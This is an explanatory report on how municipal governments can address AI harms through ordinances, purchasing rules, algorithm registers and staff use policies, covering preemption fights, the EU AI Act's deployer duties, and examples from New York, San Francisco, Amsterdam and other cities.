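# What municipal and local governments can do about AI harms

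## What powers local governments have over AI, and what limits them

Local governments are the cities, towns, counties, regions and school districts that run public services below the level of a state or nation. They deal with artificial intelligence in several roles. A city may buy software that ranks applicants for public housing, run a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, employ clerks who paste residents' letters into a commercial AI service, and decide whether a company may build a data centre. Each role relies on a different legal power, and some of these powers are much stronger than others. A mayor can usually stop city staff from using a product by signing a memo, but to stop a private firm from selling the same product in the city, the council needs a law, which the firm can challenge in court.

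In most of these dealings the city is a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system rather than the one that built it. The company that sells the city the system is the vendor. Nine capacities matter for AI, and each has its own typical harm.

| Capacity | What the local government does | A harm that falls to it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Chooses and pays for AI systems | Fraud-detection software flags honest benefit claimants, and the contract gives the city no right to inspect it |
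| Operator | Runs systems that serve residents or decide about them | A city chatbot tells a shopkeeper that an illegal practice is legal |
| Employer | Sets rules for its own staff | A social worker pastes a child's case file into a public chatbot |
| Overseer of police | Approves, funds and audits police technology | Officers arrest the wrong man after a false face-recognition match |
| School authority | Decides what pupils and teachers use | A detector labels a pupil's own essay as machine-written, and she fails the course |
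| Land-use authority | Grants zoning and building permits | A data centre's backup generators foul the air of nearby homes |
| Business regulator | Licenses and inspects local trade | An employer's hiring software screens out older applicants |
| Party to lawsuits | Sues on residents' behalf and defends claims against itself | A website turns photographs of schoolgirls into fake nudes |
| Emergency responder | Answers emergency calls and keeps services running | A caller with a cloned voice sends armed police to a quiet house |

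One purchase can involve several of these capacities. A school district that buys cameras meant to spot guns acts as a buyer, an operator and a school authority. When police respond to a false alarm, local government is also acting as law enforcement.

Business regulation is the local power now attracting the most attention. In *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), City Council speaker Julie Menin says the city regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons, while AI faces very little regulation. The city does have a precedent in Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated tools for employment decisions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country.

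### Ordinances, resolutions and administrative policies

An ordinance is a law that a local council passes; New York City calls it a local law. In some American cities, including New York, the mayor can veto an ordinance, and a larger majority of the council can override the veto. In many others, especially where the council hires a professional manager to run the administration, the mayor has no veto. An ordinance can bind private people and firms. City inspectors and the city attorney enforce it through fines, the loss of a licence or court orders. Residents can sue under an ordinance only if it gives them that right and state law allows the city to grant it.

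A resolution is a council's formal statement of position or instruction, and it usually binds no private party. If a council resolves that AI companies should slow down, for example, no company has to comply. Resolutions have some force inside city hall, where a council may use one to order a study or approve a contract. If the administration ignores the instruction, the council's remedies are the budget, a public hearing and the next election.

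Executive officials, such as a mayor, city manager, chief information officer or school superintendent, can issue administrative policies that bind staff. Supervisors enforce a policy through discipline, and the purchasing office enforces it by refusing to sign contracts that violate it. Issuing a policy takes days, while passing an ordinance takes months, but the next mayor can withdraw the policy just as quickly. Residents can rarely sue over a breach. A policy binds vendors only when its terms are written into a contract, which the city can then enforce.

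### Cities, counties and school districts

City governments often can't restrict AI in schools or jails because other local governments run them. The US Census Bureau counted about 12,500 independent school districts in 2022, most with an elected board and the power to tax. A city ordinance on how the city uses AI does not bind these districts. Counties commonly run the jail, elections and much of the welfare system, and the county sheriff is usually elected and does not answer to a mayor. A city council can therefore ban face recognition for its own police while sheriff's deputies continue to use it on the same streets.

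There are exceptions. In New York City the mayor controls the schools, and in San Francisco and Denver the city and the county are one government. European countries divide the work differently. In Germany, for example, a municipality typically maintains the school building, while the state (the *Land*) employs the teachers and runs the police.

### What a city attorney checks

If a city council wanted to require every landlord in the city to tell rental applicants when software has scored them, its attorney would check the draft against five limits, roughly in this order.

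**Authority.** American cities have no inherent right to govern under the federal Constitution. The Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907) that a state may reshape or abolish its municipalities as it pleases. A city's powers therefore depend largely on what its state grants. Under Dillon's rule, named after an Iowa judge who set it out in 1868, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those necessarily implied by such a grant, and those the city cannot do without. Courts resolve reasonable doubt about a power against the city. In Virginia, which still follows the rule, the draft can proceed only if the attorney finds a state housing or consumer protection statute that can be read to cover the landlord's notice.

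Home rule reverses the presumption by giving a local government general power to legislate, without specific permission from the state for each subject. Indiana's Home Rule Act requires courts to resolve doubt about a local government's power in its favour. But the Act withholds power over some subjects, including conduct that a state agency already regulates and the law of civil suits between private persons. An Indiana city might therefore require the landlord to give notice but have no power to let a rejected applicant sue over it.

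**State preemption.** A valid state law overrides a local law on the same point, even in a city with broad home rule. Preemption occurs when a state or national law displaces a local one, and it is express when it is written into the higher law. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, expressly preempts local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems. That clause alone would defeat the landlord ordinance in Texas. Some states' statutes on the most advanced models contain narrower preemption clauses. The usual justification is consistency. The findings in the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to state preemption of certain municipal and county regulation*, a broader bill from 2025, attribute an inconsistent patchwork of regulation across the state to local rules.

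Preemption can also be implied. A court may find that a local ordinance forbids what state law permits, or that the state has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for cities to do so. A city's attorney has to predict what a judge will infer from statutes that don't address the question directly, and careful lawyers can disagree. An ordinance on tenant screening is more likely to be preempted if the state already licenses tenant-screening firms.

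**Federal preemption.** The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Supreme Court held in *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985) that judges deciding whether federal law overrides a local ordinance analyse it just as they would a state statute. A federal act can therefore displace city law without mentioning cities. In the landlord example, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already governs the notice that a landlord owes an applicant after rejecting her because of a consumer report, and it bars additional state requirements on that subject. A careful drafter would therefore require landlords only to tell applicants, before any decision, that software will score them. A president's order to his own departments cannot preempt local law, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do so.

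**Free speech.** Rules about a business's conduct easily pass First Amendment review, but rules about what it may publish often do not. The landlord's notice is a mild form of compelled speech. Courts have been fairly tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about one's own services since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

AI companies are pressing for much more protection than that. Elon Musk's company xAI argued in its April 2026 suit against Colorado that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). RealPage also raised a speech claim against Berkeley's ban on rent-setting software. If courts fully accepted xAI's theory, governments would have to justify almost any rule on how a model behaves the way they must justify censorship.

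xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, software that generates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a preliminary injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The refusal kept the law in force, but a ruling about delay gives city attorneys little guidance on whether a similar ordinance would survive a prompt challenge.

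**Conduct outside the city.** An ordinance generally applies only within the city's boundaries, unless the state allows it to reach further. The Constitution's protection of interstate commerce also stops states and cities from favouring local firms or heavily burdening interstate trade for little local benefit. The Supreme Court relaxed part of this doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California set conditions for pork sold in the state even though nearly all the producers were elsewhere. By analogy, a city may set terms for a product that a company sells to its residents. Ordering a developer 2,000 miles away to train its model a certain way is much harder to defend. Regulating a landlord whose building is in the city doesn't raise this problem.

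### Why buying is safer than regulating

Most of these obstacles are smaller when a city governs its own operations and spending. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a Boston mayor's order that city residents make up at least half the workers on city-funded building projects. If the city had imposed the same rule on private builders as a regulation, it would have faced serious objections under the Commerce Clause. The Court upheld the order because Boston was spending its own money and so was acting as a market participant, like any other customer.

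The same reasoning applies to a city that refuses to buy hiring software that has not been independently tested for bias. The vendor can reject that condition and sell elsewhere. It has no free-speech right to a city contract on its preferred terms, and the city is not regulating anyone outside the deal. Similarly, a city can forbid its clerks to draft letters with a chatbot, because the Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

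The protection does not cover purchasing policies that punish conduct unrelated to the purchase. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labour law for this reason. A city that boycotted an AI company over how it trains models for other customers would invite the same objection, but it could avoid that objection by setting conditions only on the product it is buying. State procurement law may also require the city to accept the lowest responsible bid, and unions may have bargaining rights over software that monitors or replaces staff. A state can also take the power away from its cities. The Texas clause on the use of AI systems is broad enough that a city attorney there would want to check even internal rules against it.

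The powers that are legally safer for a city to use also cover fewer uses of AI. For example, purchasing rules protect residents from the AI systems the city itself uses, but not from those used by private landlords.

### Federal moves against state and local rules

Since 2025 the federal government has tried several ways to eliminate state AI laws. The threat to local laws depends on the method.

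Gioino recounts that Senator Ted Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The House had passed a version that covered political subdivisions as well as states, so the ban would have applied to city ordinances too.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's was the only state law the order singled out, and the Commerce Department was to publish a review of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. The order cannot repeal any law by itself. It concerns state laws, and the task force does not appear to have targeted any city so far, but its constitutional arguments would apply equally to a local ordinance.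 The order also ties some federal broadband money to a state's AI laws, which could give a legislature worried about losing that money a reason to restrict its own cities.

Colorado's 2024 AI statute, due to take effect on June 30, 2026, required developers and deployers of AI used in fields such as hiring, lending and housing to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) summarises the government's complaint, which alleged that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by compelling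 and authorising discrimination by race, sex and religion. The Justice Department pointed in particular to an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

On May 14 Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which has a compliance date of January 1, 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports. Gioino presents this as a state gutting its own law five weeks after the suit. The dates are right, but it is doubtful that the suit caused the repeal. One of the law's sponsors, state representative Brianna Titone, told Government Technology that work on a replacement had begun in the 2025 special session, months before anyone sued. The lawsuit probably made that work more urgent. Because the legislature rather than a court removed the old act, the repeal sets no precedent that a company could cite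 against a city.

The dispute has continued since Colorado repealed the statute. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the xAI litigation was ongoing and enforcement was suspended, while the state's attorney general prepared rules under the new act. A federal proposal in July still cited the repealed law as an example of bad state regulation, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has also filed in support of xAI in the Minnesota case. Defending an AI law in court can be expensive for a city. Colorado had a full attorney general's office to answer a well-funded company and the United States at the same time, and few cities have anything comparable.

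A federal statute would matter more than any of these suits, and at least two proposals were under discussion in the second half of 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In July they introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose preemption section has no three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for preemption, which is to replace a patchwork of laws with a uniform national standard.

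This bill would bar states and local governments (any "political subdivision of a State") from adopting or enforcing laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident in which one of the most capable models contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Several of the bills before New York's council in 2026 would be at risk of preemption. Most ordinary city regulation would not, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws that protect minors. The landlord ordinance would survive because it binds the landlord and places no obligations on the software's developer.

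The bar on incident reporting covers safety and security incidents "involving an AI model", including the material failure of a safety mitigation, without expressly requiring any link to catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents the whole section as a matter of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but a developer could argue that the text also blocks a city from requiring incident reports about much less capable products. The procurement exception protects rules on buying and using AI "by State governments" but omits local ones, although the preceding lines name political subdivisions. A court might well treat a city's contract terms as ordinary purchasing that falls outside the ban, but adding "and political subdivisions" to the exception would remove the doubt.

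The bill is unlikely to pass this year. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after its introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23, and the bill lapses if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft's effect on cities depends on its final wording, though under the *Hillsborough* rule a broad override of state law would normally override local law too. Until one of these bills passes, no federal statute preempts local AI rules as a class. The ABC News report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes states and cities acting on AI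 where Congress has not.

### What the EU AI Act asks of public bodies

In Europe, national law usually gives cities fairly general powers over local affairs, much like home rule, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets common rules for AI systems across the bloc. The Act is meant to stop member states from adding restrictions on selling or using AI unless it allows them to. A city council has even less room than its national parliament to regulate AI companies. The Act also gives cities duties as deployers, or users, of AI systems that no American federal law imposes.

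The heaviest of these apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many municipal tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, assigning school places, ranking job applicants and prioritising emergency calls, as well as several police uses. The list does not cover most office chatbots and translation tools.

For a high-risk system, the city must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). A benefits officer who is only allowed to accept the system's output lacks that authority. The city must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the city has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the regulator. It must also tell residents when a listed system makes, or helps to make,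 decisions about them.

Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use (Article 27). The city must describe in writing how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what specific harms they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The city sends the results to the national market-surveillance authority. Article 27 exempts systems that control road traffic or the supply of water and energy, although these are also high-risk.

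A public authority must register its use of a listed system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings, and may not use a system that the provider has failed to register. This duty is the most useful to outsiders because residents and journalists will be able to look up most entries, though police and migration uses go into a restricted section. Enforcement is less certain, because each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities.

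None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses, which concern cities most, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Public authorities may have longer for older systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2, 2030 to bring high-risk systems into compliance if the systems were already on the market when the duties began, unless their design changes significantly first. On that timetable, a city that installs benefits software in 2027 could run it for almost three years without a fundamental-rights assessment.

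Rules already in force fill part of the gap. The EU AI Act's prohibitions, which include certain forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The EU's data-protection regulation requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and it limits fully automated decisions.

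## Finding the AI systems a city uses and publishing them in a register

A city has to know which AI systems it uses before it can set conditions on them, and many cities don't know. When San Francisco supervisor Hilary Ronen asked which AI programs her city used, no single person or department could tell her, according to GovTech's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses*.

The usual remedy is an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with a description of each. American cities often call it an inventory. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and an international count found 69 active ones by 2024, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

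### Building the list

A city starts by defining in writing what counts as an AI system, because otherwise each department will apply its own definition. One office then sends every department the same questionnaire. In New York City, the Office of Technology and Innovation does this every year. It worked with 45 agencies in 2023 and later invited 24 more offices, including the city council, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024).

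A questionnaire only turns up systems that the person answering it knows about, so the office also has to check contracts. Payment records miss many tools that are free or built into other software. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists a free Google Translate widget, a donated program that picks members of citizen panels, 50 trial licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the automatic transcription built into Webex meeting software. To catch built-in features, a city can ask each vendor at renewal what AI it has added since the last contract. Its IT staff can read the release notes for major updates, check which functions an update switched on, and search network logs for AI services that employees signed up for themselves.

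The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 288-24* (2024), which added Chapter 22J to the city's administrative code, sets 22 questions about each technology. Vendors are expected to answer the first 16, on topics such as training data, accuracy and bias tests, and the department answers the rest, including those on risks and effects on jobs. This saves the department work, but it means that vendors describe the quality of their own products.

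Next the office ranks the systems by how much a mistake would harm a resident. A system used for benefits decisions ranks above one that writes captions, because a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay rent and a garbled caption is only a nuisance. The city uses the ranking to decide which systems to test first and which register entries need the most detail.

Before publication, staff rewrite technical notes so the public can understand them, and decide what to withhold. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) studied how Dutch organisations carry out these steps and list "gaming the system" as one of the issues at this stage. For example, a person who knows exactly what triggers a fraud check can avoid triggering it.

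Once a register is published, the city has to keep updating it. San Francisco's ordinance requires departments to report changes, but it also requires the city to delete tools it no longer uses. A resident therefore can't look up a system used in a decision about her two years ago if the city has since stopped using it. New York's report for 2025 instead kept the entry for the city's MyCity chatbot and noted that the city had decommissioned the chatbot in February 2026.

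### How the definition changes the list

New York's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report their "algorithmic tools" each year. A tool counts only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. Under the city's guidance, a risk score that decides who gets a service counts if machine learning chose its inputs, but a model that predicts which city vehicles will break down does not, because it has no material effect on the public. The guidance also excludes an online benefits form that applies criteria fixed by state law, because applying fixed rules is not data analysis as the law defines it.

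That last exclusion could hide some important systems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a Dutch city whose register lists a tool called Avola as high risk. Avola turns welfare law into a set of rules, and caseworkers use it when deciding whether someone qualifies for benefits. It does not learn from data, so New York's guidance would probably exclude it.

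Copying the EU's definition would create a different gap. According to Peljto and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act exclude logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, from the definition of AI. New York's guidance covers an agency's use of logistic regression to rank its clients. A city that cares about harm would do better to list systems based on their effect on residents, whatever technique they use.

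Broad definitions can also make a register harder to use, because readers have to pick out the entries that matter. In its report for 2024, New York clarified that tools which create or edit information for the public count as having a material impact. The number of reported tools rose from 46 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 86 in 2025. Some of that growth came from better reporting rather than new AI. For example, the comptroller's office took part for the first time in 2025 and listed a Google Translate widget it had used since 2014. The list now mixes captioning and translation tools with a model that scores children's risk of abuse. San Francisco deals with this problem by exempting cybersecurity tools and routine office uses such as transcription and spellchecking, provided they do not affect people's rights or services.

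### What a good entry contains

Amsterdam uses a statistical model to set the official value of all real estate in the city each year. The model's summary in the Dutch Algorithm Register labels it "impactful", lists it as in use and records a data-protection impact assessment. An owner who thinks the city has overvalued her flat would have to look in the full entry for more specific information.

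| Field | What the owner needs to learn |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the city does with the estimate, such as setting her property tax |
| Data | Which sales and building records the model uses, and how old they are |
| Vendor | Who built the model and who can correct it |
| Human role | Whether an assessor reviews the estimates and can change one |
| Tests | How far past estimates missed real sale prices, by neighbourhood and type of home |
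| Contact | Which team answers questions, with an address that works |
| Route of appeal | How to object, and by what date |

Registers tend to cover the items at the top of this table better than those at the bottom. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from national and international lists. Nearly all the lists had a field describing the system, but only the US federal inventory had one for appeals, and only the French and US lists covered outside evaluation. New York's 18 required items include neither tests nor appeals. San Francisco requests the results of any bias tests and a way to report errors, but none of its 22 questions covers how to challenge a decision.

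New York's entry for its child-protection model is detailed but incomplete. The model ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. According to the entry, a quality-assurance team reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, the ranking is used only to select cases for this review, and neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The entry also gives the number of past records used for training (815,284), but it omits the model's error rate and whether the model selects some groups of families more often than others.

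Even a full register entry can miss hazards. The one for Avola describes the data, the caseworker's discretion, the complaints procedure and the articles of law behind the rules, and it records two impact assessments. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map the system around the tool. The participants identified hazards that the entry alone did not reveal, including wrongful denials that people could not contest. Eight participants are too few to show how common such gaps are, but the hazards they found were in the welfare office's work surrounding the software, which a description of the software would not normally cover.

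### How the main registers compare

The Dutch and UK totals below are Das and Guha's, from the summer of 2026.

| Register | Started | Size or latest state | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 2020 | 5 entries in 2021 | Voluntary |
| Amsterdam | 2020 | 3 entries in 2021; part of the national register since January 2025 | Voluntary |
| Netherlands | 2022 | 1,507 records | Voluntary |
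| United Kingdom | 2021 | 133 records | Compulsory for central departments since 2024; voluntary for councils |
| New York City | First report covers 2022 | 86 tools in 2025 | Annual report under Local Law 35 |
| San Francisco | 2025 | Described as preliminary in February 2026 | Ordinance (Chapter 22J) |
| San José | Not dated here | Public inventory online in April 2026 | City policy |

The Dutch register is the largest of these and still growing. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) reports that more than 500 public bodies had contributed by April 2026 and that the interior ministry wanted 1,600 entries by the end of the year. An entry can cover more than one system. Amsterdam, for example, has a single entry for several kinds of shape-recognition software, and its impact-assessment field is blank.

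British councils have used the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard much less. The UK has roughly 380 principal councils and 133 published records. Even if each record came from a different council, about two thirds of councils would have published nothing, and many of the records must come from the central departments that have to publish.

San Francisco has the strongest enforcement procedure of the American cities in the table. Anyone who believes a department has left out a system can send written notice to the chief information officer, and the department then has 30 days to correct the omission. Each quarter, the officer reports valid complaints that haven't been corrected to the Board of Supervisors, which must schedule a hearing at which the department head explains how the department will comply. The city's Controller also reviews every department's answers annually.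 The ordinance provides no fines and rules out damages.

Despite these powers, the city has not yet produced a list that it calls complete. The ordinance set a deadline of one year after it took effect, or January 2026. City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025), a catalogue page updated in February 2026, still warned that the inventory might be incomplete. The page may have been out of date, but residents had no way to tell.

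*How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* (Liu, 2026) reports that San José's inventory covers the functions and technical details of the city's AI tools. The inventory is based on a city policy, so a later administration could easily drop it.

### Who reads registers, and what they miss

No city has a complete independent list of its AI systems, so researchers have to estimate what its register leaves out. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a catalogue of government technology in Europe. They could match only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch records to entries in the Dutch register, and six of its 135 UK records to entries in the UK register. Neither the catalogue nor the registers are close to complete, but the true gaps are probably smaller than these counts. The same system can appear under two names, and the catalogue contains many pilots, while 91% of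 the Dutch register's entries describe systems in use.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found more direct evidence of error in a December 2023 report, which judged 15 of the 20 federal AI inventories it reviewed incomplete or inaccurate. Federal agencies have larger staffs than most city departments, so there is little reason to expect an unaudited city list to be better.

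The best evidence on how registers are used is *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), which draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. Public bodies disclosed information selectively, and the watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. Citing her research, Peljto and colleagues report that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment. Participation has since grown. According to de Troya and colleagues, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

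New York asked the public about its register at four sessions in Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, each with 10 to 30 people. In response, it added questions about how autonomous each tool is and how often staff use it. It is hard to find a documented case of a city changing or stopping an AI system because somebody read its register entry. New York's entry for the MyCity chatbot does not include the reason it was closed or how often its answers were wrong.

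Nieuwenhuizen found a possible benefit inside government. Registering a system can make civil servants ask whether it has a legal basis, whether they have managed its risks and whether they need it at all. She calls this a meaningful box-ticking exercise. The effect is plausible, but interviews with officials can't show how many bad systems registration has stopped.

### The "Dutch Comfort" dispute

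The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers within a month of their launch. He saw them as a way to treat AI as an ordinary public utility monitored by its users, and argued that the possibility of being watched would improve how cities behave. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that he was praising a list of harmless systems. The two registers then held eight entries in total, on subjects such as chatbots, parking control and complaints about public space. They contained nothing on policing or welfare, where automated systems had done the most damage. A Dutch scandal over false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud had brought down the national government that year.

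Cath and Jansen called this "ethics theater" and doubted that the sensitive systems would ever appear. They also noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries from its register's main page without explanation, including one for cameras that monitored social distancing during the pandemic.

That description was accurate in 2021, but the prediction was too pessimistic. Dutch entries now cover Avola and, in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam's programme for safety and care. New York's police department lists face recognition, gunshot detection and Patternizr, a program that looks for related crimes. The entries vary in quality. The one for Patternizr describes its training data in some detail, while the one for face recognition refers to the vendor's proprietary data. None of the three New York entries gives the tool's error rate or how often officers use it.

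Another of their objections, that registers are incomplete, has held up better. A city register normally covers only the city's own systems, so it will miss cameras that a national police force or a private company runs on the same street. Public bodies also withhold some details deliberately. According to Digital Government, the Dutch competition regulator describes certain algorithms only in broad terms because full disclosure could undermine its investigations.

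Floridi was right that cities could easily add more systems. His claim about scrutiny has weaker support, since the people best placed to scrutinize the systems told Nieuwenhuizen that the registers were of little use to them. The disciplining effect she describes is closer to what he hoped for, but it depends on officials expecting scrutiny, and they will stop expecting it if nobody follows up on entries. On this evidence, a register is useful mainly for internal management. To hold a city to account, outsiders also need test results and someone with the power to act on them.

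### How an outsider can check a register

- Start from outside the register. Take five systems from news reports, council minutes or contracts and look for each one. Then look at the departments that report nothing. In New York 39 of 58 agencies reported no tools for 2025, including the Housing Authority and the Department of Probation. Those answers may be correct, but a council member can ask how each agency checked.
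- Read the entries on policing, welfare and child protection first, and look for error rates and a route of appeal. A privacy assessment does not show that a system is accurate.
- Compare the list with last year's. New York's police department reported four tools for 2024 and three for 2025, and its pages in the newer report do not explain the drop. Where a city deletes retired systems, as San Francisco does, save a copy.
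- Compare the date of publication with the date of first use. Residents can't influence a purchase they learn about two years later.
- Find out who checks the entries, and report a missing system to see what happens. In San Francisco, ask for the Controller's latest compliance letter as well.
- Ask the staff who run the register to name one system that the city changed, delayed or dropped while preparing its entry. If they have published dozens of entries and can't name one, registration probably happens after the real decisions.

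## Writing rules for a city's own use of AI

A register lists the systems a city already has, but staff also need rules on how they may use AI. For example, a caseworker may want to know whether she can paste a client's letter into ChatGPT, or a manager may want to switch off a faulty tool. Many American cities have written such rules since chatbots became popular, often by copying one another.

### Policy, resolution or ordinance

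Culver City's *Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) Governance Policy* (2026), an administrative policy, came from the California city's technology department through the city manager's office and took effect in March. Employees who break it can lose their jobs.

The City of Arlington's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) has more political weight because the Texas city's council adopted it 9–0 in June. Although the council acted by resolution, staff who break the policy can be disciplined under the city's rules, and the city can end the contract of a vendor that ignores it.

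Other resolutions are not binding. In *The Berkeley Rule*, Bartlett and Tregub (2026) asked the council of Berkeley, California, to endorse ten principles, such as "Put Residents First" and "Catalyze Civic Wealth", and to encourage staff to consider them. An August draft (City of Berkeley, 2025) would have required the city manager to start a use policy and explore three tiers of risk. In January 2026 a council committee asked for less prescriptive wording, and the version on the council's March 10 agenda leaves out those instructions. The agenda does not show how the council voted. Even if the resolution passed, an employee could ignore all ten principles without breaking a rule. In *Citywide Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, O’Keefe (2026) made a more practical proposal in January, that Berkeley's city manager write guidelines for staff.

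Austin set out its rules in a staff memo in December 2025, according to Hoodline's *Austin Requires Human Oversight For City AI* (2026). Before the city deploys AI that would eliminate or significantly change jobs, it must notify the affected workers and consult their unions. It may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on AI output that no human has verified. But management can still go ahead with a deployment if a union objects. Texas also bars cities from collective bargaining with most of their employees, so their unions can't write these rules into a labour contract. Local government workers in New York have firmer protection. *Legislative Victory* (2026), a summary by the public employees' union CSEA, describes a state law that has protected them from displacement by AI since December 19, 2025.

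Somerville, Massachusetts, is considering an ordinance, which a new mayor couldn't withdraw alone. Councillors introduced a draft in November 2026 that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions (Cortez, 2026, *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*).

| City | Form | What the city can enforce | What it only recommends or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Resolution, March 2026 version | Nothing | All ten principles |
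| Austin | Staff memo | Human review, notice to workers, union consultation | What happens if the union objects |
| Culver City | Administrative policy | Seven banned uses and a duty to report harm | How to apply broad principles such as equity |
| Arlington | Policy adopted by resolution | A risk assessment and the city manager's written decision before high-risk use | A fuller impact assessment, which the city need only "consider" |
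| Somerville | Draft ordinance | Two bans, if the council adopts them | Everything, until the council votes |

### Which uses to ban

Culver City's seven banned uses include covert face recognition, social scoring, autonomous weapons and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people. The ban on automated decisions is easier to apply than some of the others, because a supervisor can find out whether software denied a permit without human review. "Cognitive behavioral manipulation" is much vaguer, and a strict reader might apply it to a cleverly worded reminder about a parking fine. The ban on deepfakes covers any computer-generated video of a person saying something that person never said, so the city might break it by using AI to dub the mayor's message into Spanish.

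Arlington's bans follow state law, and several depend on intent. The city may not deploy a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", but cities rarely buy biased software on purpose. The ban would not cover a tool that discriminates unintentionally because it learned from biased past decisions. Arlington would have to catch that tool in its risk assessment, which covers discriminatory outcomes.

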